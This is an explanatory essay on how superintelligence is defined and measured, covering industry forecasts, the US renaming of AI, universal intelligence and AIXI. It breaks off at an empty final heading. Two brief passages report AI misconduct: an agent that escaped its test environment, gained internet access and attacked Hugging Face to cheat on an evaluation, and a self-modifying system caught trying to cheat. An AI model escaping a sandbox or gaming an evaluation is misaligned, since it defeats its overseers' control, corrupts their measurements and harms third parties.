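# Superintelligence as the optimisation of cognition, and the claims made for it

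## What do superintelligence and cognitive optimisation mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The term usually refers to a machine more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches human ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks. The idea is about sixty years old, and AI companies now use the term in policy papers for something they expect to build.

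Cognitive optimisation is a broader notion than superintelligence. It means improving thinking, in a person or a machine, as measured by some chosen standard. Superintelligence would be the result of carrying that improvement far past the human range. How much sense this makes depends on what counts as better thinking, and existing definitions differ on that more than their similar wording suggests.

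### Good, Bostrom and the three forms

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". He held that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess, since today's leading models are neural networks.

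In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. This definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom did not count them as intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), instead requires the intellect to "greatly" exceed human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions leave open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious.

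*AI as IA* remarks that explanations of this kind start from general human intelligence and treat superintelligence as more of the same. Most people understand the word that way, but Bostrom's definition does not strictly require it. A system could outperform every chemist for one reason and every lawyer for another, unrelated reason.

Some people also use the word for systems that far surpass humans in one narrow field, according to a report from CYD Campus, the Swiss government's cyber-defence research centre. Bostrom calls these "domain-specific" superintelligence. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, would be one. Without a qualifier, "superintelligence" means the general kind.

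Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. The book's example, quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), is an emulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do about a millennium of intellectual work (a little over 900 years) in an eight-hour working day. The thesis estimate assumes no laboratory work, because cells and chemical reactions would not speed up.

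A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Their joint performance must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to *Collective superintelligence*, an entry by Leo and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. A company is a modest collective intelligence. A machine version might be millions of copies of one AI model working in parallel. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) would accept these copies as a single system in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on artificial superintelligence (ASI).

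The remaining form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks in ways that people, in practice, cannot. Bostrom compares its advantage over humans to the advantage humans have over other animals. Adding more chimpanzees, or giving each one more time, would not produce a proof in geometry.

These forms help with different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would probably be only a bit faster than one. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually create the others, so in the long run all three could do the same things. In the short run, "more intelligent" could mean any of three rather different improvements.

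### Better than whom?

Good compared his machine with any one man, and Bostrom compared his with the best human brain in practically every field. Later definitions use different comparisons. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes possible future systems that exceed expert skill in most domains and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations. "Most" is weaker than Bostrom's "practically every", but the comparison with a corporation adds a requirement for output. Output is distinct from skill, since ten thousand competent clerks can also produce a great deal.

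Genewein and colleagues require much more. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem, and it must do this on virtually all tasks, perhaps ten times faster. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years per problem. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because the human standard would otherwise keep rising as tools improved. Without a cut-off date, the experts could, in principle, spend their ten years building an ASI and then let it solve the problem.

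OpenAI has instead let the standard change as AI improves. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduced a policy paper which, as quoted in gentic.news' *OpenAI Publishes 'Intelligence Age' Policy Blueprint, Framing Superintelligence as Active Transition* (2026), describes systems that outperform the smartest humans "even when they are assisted by AI". Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported on the same paper for Fortune but gave the definition without those last words. They matter a good deal, but the quoted definition does not specify which AI the humans may use. If they may use the system being tested, they can always submit its answer as their own, so it can outperform them only when they change that answer for the worse. If they may use only last year's model, the requirement is far easier to meet.

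Suppose a machine is far better than any single person at every intellectual task, but no better than a large research institute working for a decade. Good would call it ultraintelligent and Bostrom would call it superintelligent, but Genewein and colleagues would not. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive by some year can therefore be right under one definition and wrong under another, even if everyone agrees on what the machine can do.

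Some researchers would stop using human performance as the standard for AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human baselines tie evaluation to human tasks and constraints, and that there are too many possible skills to test one by one. It proposes evaluating systems by how quickly they adapt to new tasks instead. However, its definition still includes a human comparison, since it requires a system to become able to exceed humans at any task humans can do.

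### Better by what measure?

To optimise is to make some measure as high (or as low) as possible, so nothing is optimal until someone has chosen the measure. A doctor who reads scans can find nearly every tumour by calling back nearly every patient, but this would send many healthy people for a biopsy. Whether the doctor is doing well depends on how those two results are weighed. Even a theoretically optimal agent is optimal only by a chosen measure. Genewein and colleagues discuss AIXI, a mathematical agent that earns the highest possible reward on a weighted average over all computable environments. It does not earn the highest reward in every environment, so another choice of weights could favour another agent.

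The phrase "optimising cognition" also covers two separate projects: building a better thinker and making people think better. *AI as IA* treats AI as a means to the second, which it calls intellectual augmentation. Success in one project does not bring success in the other. A company could build a machine that writes flawless legal arguments while its users' own arguments stay the same or get worse from lack of practice. Even "people think better" can mean two things, because a person may think better with the tool but no better than before, or worse, once it is gone.

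Another choice is which kind of scale to use for the result. A rank-order scale gives only the order, like finishing places in a race, so it doesn't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, a ratio of 1.36 rather than 2. A ratio scale, such as weight or duration, has equal steps and a true zero. Four kilograms is twice two kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

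Calling one system more intelligent than another requires only a ranking. Placing a system halfway between the average person and the best expert requires an interval scale. Calling it twice as intelligent as another requires a ratio scale, which has units of equal size throughout and a zero that means no intelligence at all.

Many measures of AI rank systems against people. *What is AI superintelligence?*, from Australia's ADM+S research centre, describes a scale on which a "competent" system is as good as half of skilled adults. The image generator DALL-E could rank near the top because it makes pictures that 99% of people could not, or near the bottom because it draws mutant hands that no human would. A percentile scale also stops at the best human, so it cannot show how far beyond people a system has gone.

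Speed is easy to quantify because time has a true zero, so "10,000 times faster" has a definite meaning. *Superintelligence 5* notes that it is not obvious how to multiply quality by a factor. The time a system takes to adapt to a new task also has a true zero, but someone still has to decide how a week spent learning Portuguese compares with a week spent learning surgery.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same title, notes that the essay refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress in capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next piece of text is about as uncertain as a choice among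 ten equally likely options. Halving perplexity is a well-defined achievement, but it does not establish whether a model is twice as capable or how far it exceeds a person. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That seems too quick, since a vague limit can be made precise, but until someone relates perplexity to human ability, nobody could tell when a system had reached the limit.

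### Comparing minds without a single number

Some comparisons need no common scale. An ability profile lists a system's score on each kind of task. One system dominates another if it scores at least as high on every kind of task and higher on at least one. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each of three imaginary systems solves. Its last three columns give weighted averages, with the weights listed in the order mathematics, diagnosis, negotiation.

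| System | Mathematics | Diagnosis | Negotiation | Equal weights | Weights 20/20/60 | Weights 70/20/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 60 | 76.7 | 70 | 85 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 56 | 66 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 95 | 68.3 | 79 | 51.5 |

A dominates B, so it comes out ahead whatever positive weights one picks. C comes second with equal weights, first when negotiation is given enough weight, and last when mathematics is. If mathematics and diagnosis always get equal weight, C overtakes A once negotiation carries more than about 46% of the total. The question of whether A or C is more intelligent has no answer until someone chooses the weights.

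The averages also depend on the assumption that a point means the same thing everywhere on a test. If the examiners rewrote the negotiation test so that A, B and C scored 80, 70 and 90, the order on that test would not change, but A would now beat C by 82 to 76 under the 20/20/60 weights. A would still dominate B after any rewriting that kept the order the same, because dominance depends only on rank order within each task.

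*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an economic model from Google DeepMind, gives a case where a single score hides a difference that matters. A coder has skills of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer has the reverse. The model combines the two skills using the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the weaker one, so each worker scores 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. The two look interchangeable by that score, but a team with equal shares of coders and writers averages 5 on both skills and scores 5, while a team of coders still scores 1.8. The model also has coordinators, who score 1 on both skills, so any coder dominates them on those two tasks. But coordinators are better at helping others work together, and coders no longer dominate them once that ability is added to the list. Dominance always depends on which tasks are listed, and it is harder to achieve on a longer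 list.

Imas and colleagues define superintelligence largely in these terms. In their definition, it exceeds every human on each task and in coordination, and it coordinates so well that output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" is close to dominance but allows a few exceptions, so somebody has to judge how much they matter. His "greatly" also requires more than a ranking, because it refers to the size of a gap.

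Claims about what superintelligence will do for the world, or to it, often go well beyond these definitions. Five assumptions recur beneath the promises, and many of the warnings share at least the first few:

1. Intelligence is one quantity, so that every mind, human or machine, has a place on a single scale.
2. People can measure that quantity and deliberately raise it.
3. It has no ceiling near the human level.
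4. More of it converts into the promised results, such as cures, discoveries and economic growth.
5. People in general share in the gain, whether through those results or through better thinking of their own.

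## What do proponents promise?

Most of the people who promise superintelligence run AI companies or invest in them, and since September 2026 the US government has used the word too. They make four kinds of claim:

- AI will exceed people in every domain.
- AI will solve problems that people cannot.
- AI will make each person more capable.
- Superhuman AI is already here.

Some of these claims can be true when others are false. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, predicts the shapes of proteins far faster than laboratories can determine them, but it cannot draft a contract. Most proponents make several of the claims at once, often in the same essay, so readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another.

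### AI that exceeds people in every domain

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told his shareholders in June 2024 that AI would be 10,000 times smarter than people within ten years. In 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Multiples like these make sense only on a ratio scale, and IQ, the most familiar measure of intelligence, is not a ratio scale.

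In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He based this on calculations per second, a measure with a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one amount is a billion times another. But calculations per second measure hardware, and the forecast holds for intelligence only if a billion times the calculation gives a billion times the intelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources behind it. If so, each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence, and a billionfold increase adds nine times that amount.

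Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days", but he did not say how many times smarter than humans it would be. Morris (2024) reported the forecast in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His description combines all three of Bostrom's forms (quality, numbers and speed), and it is easier to test than Son's figure because people can check each part separately.

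Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024 and announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders considered this within reach, but they gave no date and did not list any diseases it would cure.

### AI that solves problems people cannot

DeepMind, the laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded in London in 2010, used to describe its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In April 2025 Hassabis told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease was within reach, perhaps in the next decade or so. The plan assumes that a lack of intelligence is holding back progress on disease, energy and physics alike.

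Altman made much the same diagnosis in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, naming intelligence and energy as the "fundamental limiters on human progress". He expects both to become abundant in the 2030s, after which, given good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". His own qualifications, "theoretically" and "good governance", are large. In *The Intelligence Age*, he also predicted that within a couple of decades people would do things that "would have seemed like magic to our grandparents", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares we could have superintelligence*.

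Altman expects progress to speed up through several self-reinforcing loops. AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, while the money AI earns pays for more data centres and robots eventually build more robots. He suggests researchers might do a decade's work in a year, which would be ten times as fast, or in a month, which would be 120 times as fast, but he doesn't say which he expects. He also concedes that today's tools are only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", since no AI system updates its own code fully on its own.

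Amodei's promise is narrower. He thinks powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He reaches this estimate by asking what limits research besides a lack of intelligence.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on superintelligence, wants AI to provide the solutions without being superior to people at everything. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), he proposed systems that stay within set limits, serve people and tend to specialise, for instance in medicine. This is superintelligence in Bostrom's "domain-specific" sense. The approach is appealing because a system can diagnose rare diseases without knowing property law, and a specialised system may be easier to control. But specialised systems may still depend on general ones. Microsoft's 2025 diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, got its best results when it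 ran on o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

### AI that makes each person more capable

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave this promise its best-known name in *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025). He wrote that everyone would have their own superintelligence to help them reach their goals, be better friends and "grow to become the person you aspire to be". He contrasted this with the plan he attributed to others in the industry, which was to automate all valuable work and have humanity live on a dole. He also acknowledged new safety risks and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

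Zuckerberg proposed no measure of personal empowerment, and some of that empowerment would cancel out. If the buyer and seller of a house have equally brilliant negotiators, the sale may go through faster, but neither has an advantage on the price.

In 2024 Altman described a "personal AI team, full of virtual experts in different areas", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) restated as a personal army of PhDs. His 2025 essay adds that one person will get far more done in 2030 than in 2020, though experts who embrace the tools will probably still be much better than novices. He also hopes to make superintelligence cheap. The average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, so at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour a dollar of electricity would cover nearly 20,000 queries, though harder questions may cost rather more. In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), Altman suggested that AI might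 find a cure for cancer with 10 gigawatts of computing power, which would use $1.5 million of electricity an hour at the same price.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes of "intelligence too cheap to meter". The phrase echoes a 1954 forecast about electricity by Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which has not come true, since household electricity is still metered.

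The same essay is inconsistent about what people will contribute. It says that ideas will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, but also that "we will be limited by good ideas" and that people who have ideas but cannot build anything will finally get their chance. Both could be true if AI supplies the means and people decide what is worth doing. But a system that exceeded people in virtually all domains would presumably have better ideas too, including ideas about what its user would enjoy, so it is hard to see why people's ideas would be the scarce resource.

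Kurzweil's prediction avoids this problem because the intelligence would be inside people. He expected humans and computers to merge around 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Altman also thinks that some people will "plug in" through brain-computer interfaces, while many others will choose to live much as they do now.

None of this guarantees that people in general will share in the gain, and Altman does not claim otherwise. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. He proposes solving alignment first, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then spreading access widely, without giving any person, company or country too much control.

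OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 treats sharing the gains from AI as a job for policy. The newsletter Superhuman AI summarised the paper's three goals as distributing the abundance from AI, reducing the risks and widening access. It cited ideas such as a four-day working week and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. In August a new team at OpenAI started a blog on how to restructure a free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency. Ball (2026) explained in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that the blog's posts give only their authors' views.

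### Superhuman AI as something already here

In 2025 Altman wrote that ChatGPT was, in some big sense, "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived", because hundreds of millions of people rely on it. This is power in the sense of reach, which a popular search engine also has.

By July 2026 he had gone further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote the same on X. The AI researcher Joshua Achiam argued that month that superhuman AI is already here. This can be a much weaker claim than saying superintelligence is here, depending on how many tasks it covers, since pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century.

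Altman and Musk made their remarks after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, gained internet access and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity. He said an AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

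Jackson and Altman were partly talking about different things. In Kurzweil's version, the singularity is an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. In Altman's, it is gradual, and "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". If Altman is right, daily life still looking normal is no evidence against him. But almost any new ability can then count as evidence for him, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, which makes his claim very hard to test.

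### The forecasts so far

| Speaker | Date | What is said to increase | Promised result | Time given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Calculations per second | Humans merge with computers | Human-level AI around 2029, merger around 2045 |
| Son | June 2024 | "Smartness", 10,000-fold | AI far beyond any person | Ten years |
| Sutskever and colleagues | June 2024 | Intelligence, along with safety | A safe superintelligence | None |
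| Altman | September 2024 | Machine intelligence | A team of virtual experts for each person | "A few thousand days" for superintelligence |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Expertise, speed and number of copies | 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress in 5 to 10 | Powerful AI possibly as early as 2026 |
| Hassabis | April 2025 | Ability to solve scientific problems | The end of disease | Perhaps a decade or so |
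| Altman | June 2025 | Intelligence and energy | In theory, almost anything else | Novel insights in 2026, robots in 2027, abundance in the 2030s |
| Zuckerberg | July 2025 | Personal agency | A superintelligence for everyone | "In sight" |
| Suleyman | November 2025 | Skill in chosen domains | Better medicine, under human control | None for the programme as a whole |

Few of these dates have arrived. Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". That has come true, and arguably already had when he wrote it. In May 2025, a month before his essay, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. Since 1969, the best known method for such matrices had needed 49. Altman was less certain about robots that can do tasks in the real world, which he wrote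 "may" arrive in 2027.

Altman's "a few thousand days" is harder to assess. Two thousand days from late September 2024 is March 2030, and four thousand is September 2035. He added that it might take longer.

Lockwood, in his notes on AI predictions, records Amodei as expecting superintelligence "as early as 2026". *Machines of Loving Grace* was more cautious, giving 2026 as the earliest date for powerful AI and allowing that it could take much longer. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, which moved the earliest date to 2027, a small delay. A forecast that gives only an earliest date does not fail when that date passes, so it deserves less credit than Altman's forecast for 2026, which could have turned out wrong.

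### "Super Intelligence" as the US government's name for AI

The word acquired a second, much broader meaning in September 2026, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made AI sound fake and proposed "super intelligence" instead. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted that this was already a technical term. Trump then polled his followers on Truth Social, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

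On 29 September he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. They also "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms, according to the order as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

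The order justifies the change with promises like those of the companies. It describes today's frontier systems as technologies that "increasingly amplify human ingenuity" and let Americans achieve "what was previously impossible" in science, medicine and nearly every other field. However, it defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, namely a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. This definition covers far more than frontier systems, including spam filters.

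The order has little legal effect for now because it does not change statutes, existing regulations or contracts. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey advised privacy and AI governance professionals that organisations will therefore have to manage two vocabularies for what may be the same systems. The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence.

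Agencies have adopted the name unevenly. On 2 October the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". Inside the Suits found that by 29 October the site had become "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order even refers to the previous administration's "SI policies". In December Giella still found both terms on government pages. For example, the Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" science, but half of the 12 listed projects had "AI" in their descriptions.

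California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models that have reached superintelligence or are close to it.

Lieu's usage keeps a distinction that is lost in the federal order's definition. Under that definition, the United States has had Super Intelligence for decades, so nobody can forecast its arrival. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December for a ban on superintelligence, which would outlaw spam filters if the federal definition applied. Trump himself sometimes seems to have the older meaning in mind. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said that month. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

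### Does the word serve marketing?

The renaming was partly public relations. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described it as a rebrand "amid calls to rein in its development". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that technology executives had come to the White House for a summit, where they signed a separate accord.

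Critics have long made a similar charge against the companies. TechSpot noted that Altman forecast superintelligence in "a few thousand days" while OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion. He published *Abundant Intelligence* a day after the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as it built 10 gigawatts of data centres, the amount of computing power he thought might be enough to cure cancer. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) finds that many of his statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than thoughtful views about the future. Some people dismissed the attack on Hugging Face as a marketing stunt. Safe Superintelligence is perhaps the clearest case of the word's appeal to investors. It raised $1 billion within three months of its founding, with no product to sell.

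Altman's motive for making the claim does not make it false, and there is evidence that he believes it. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, when he had no AI company to promote, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The newsletter article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes him as "hardly a disinterested observer" but still treats his 2025 essay as a serious attempt to inform and persuade. Kahn (2025) cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that modifies its own code, as a sign that Altman might be right that the takeoff had started. He was less sure that the takeoff would be gentle, because researchers had caught that system trying to cheat.

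Amodei anticipated the charge in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he explained that Anthropic had written little about the benefits of AI partly because companies that do so can sound like propagandists. But Anthropic also has investors and products, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful still advertises its power. Even a sincere founder can be wrong. The financial motive is a good reason to give little weight to a founder's confidence and to look instead at what the systems can do.

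### Warnings that share the premise

The best-known call to stop superintelligence is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published in October 2025. Its signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern deep learning. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it.

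The statement describes superintelligence much as the companies do, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It presents building this within the coming decade as the companies' goal, so a signer need not expect them to meet it. But a prohibition would make little sense to someone who thought superintelligence impossible. The signers even accept some of the promised benefits, agreeing that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. They disagree with the companies mainly about whether anyone can control superintelligence and who should decide whether to build it.

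Warnings about superintelligence also run into the problems of measurement. The statement mostly avoids them because its definition is close to dominance, but Wang's "1000x smarter" needs a ratio scale, as does Son's figure of 10,000.

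## Can intelligence be defined as one quantity to maximise?

Neither Son nor Wang said what quantity their multiples of human intelligence refer to, but several theorists have proposed one, in definitions precise enough to test. It is fairly easy to write down a single number for every mind, but much harder to justify the choices that go into it.

### Universal intelligence

The best-known proposal comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) draws on expert definitions of human intelligence and defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this definition exact, Legg and Hutter used the framework of reinforcement learning, in which the environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats.

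One of their examples is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. The same framework covers chess, surgery and running a company, since the reward can depend on anything that happens.

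An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward added up over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
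- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a long random string has no short program.
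- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ (sigma) means that one adds up the results for all the environments.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They weighted them using Occam's razor instead, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. The number after 2, 4, 6, 8 could be 10, or 58 if a certain fourth-degree polynomial produced the sequence. Both answers fit, but an examiner would accept only 10 because its rule is much simpler.

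Legg and Hutter then ranked some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, also scores low because it can only play chess. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher than Deep Blue, and one that also looks two steps ahead scores higher still. These comparisons are easy because the better agent can exploit simple patterns that the weaker one misses. For more complex agents, Legg and Hutter concede that proving which scores higher is usually difficult.

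They also did not know where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they thought people might not score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use the scale to define superintelligence, because the term means intelligence far beyond that of people.

The weights also make any one human task nearly irrelevant. If chess takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the coin game, its weight is less than 10^(−300) of the coin game's, and a trillion tasks as complex as chess would together still count for almost nothing. Two agents could therefore have practically the same score even if one were far better at medicine, law and engineering.

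### AIXI, the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter first described in 2000. It works as follows:

1. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives simpler ones more weight.
2. After each observation and reward, it raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted them well and lowers the weight of the others, using Bayes' rule.
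3. For each action open to it, it works out the future rewards under every hypothesis, assuming that it goes on choosing well, and takes the action with the highest weighted average.

AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. It tries an unfamiliar action whenever what it might learn is likely to bring enough extra reward later.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general. To find the shortest program that does a given task, one would have to try all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Even if K were known, weighing every possible future would take an impractical amount of computation.

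Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, nevertheless use the score to place machine intelligence on a continuum. AGI lies somewhere along it, ASI lies well above AGI, and AIXI is the endpoint. They set no threshold for AGI or ASI and say they do not mean the score literally. They accept that a real system's abilities may be uneven even if the ideal score rises smoothly with computing power.

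They also note that some algorithms approximate AIXI and keep improving as they get more computing power. The brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily. So the scale extends far beyond any existing system, but the resources needed to reach its higher levels may not be available.

An agent that ranks high on the scale may not be very useful on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns against riding in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI. Google's driving system would drive better because it starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads, though it would do worse than AIXI at almost anything else. Genewein and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data. They accept that a specialised algorithm might still win on a particular set of benchmarks, but argue that AIXI must eventually do better as the set grows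 broader.

Universal intelligence does not support claims that a machine will be thousands of times smarter than a person. All scores lie between 0 and 1, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that it is natural to choose the weights so that acting at random scores 1/2. AIXI would then score less than twice as much as a random agent. A score near zero would not mean an absence of intelligence, since getting as little reward as possible is just as hard as getting as much as possible. The scale therefore lacks the meaningful zero that "twice as intelligent" requires.

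### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out general intelligence. Suppose a learner has to label three mushrooms as edible or poisonous and has already seen the correct labels for two. There are eight ways to label the three. If all eight are equally likely, the third mushroom is as likely to be edible as poisonous, whatever the first two were. Every learner, including AIXI, will therefore be right half the time on average, which is no better than tossing a coin.

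*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version of this result that holds for any algorithm and any training data. It also identifies the result's weakness, which is that treating all labellings as equally likely assumes that what the learner has seen is no evidence about what it has not seen. But real mushrooms that look and smell alike usually belong to the same species.

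Equal weighting is a strange assumption because nearly all possible data is noise. Fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks happen to suit it. Legg and Hutter reply more simply that the theorems do not apply to their measure because it does not weight environments equally.

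Some results of this kind involve no averaging. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) collects proofs that no method of learning patterns in streams of 0s and 1s succeeds in every situation. The reason is simple for methods that a computer can carry out. For any program that predicts the next digit, one can write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the opposite digit, so the first program mispredicts every digit of the second's output.

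This limit is real, but it should not worry anyone who builds AI. The stream that defeats a program is constructed to defeat that particular program, and few natural processes work that way. A method can fail on the stream constructed against it and still outperform its rivals on nearly everything people want done.

### Who chooses the weights?

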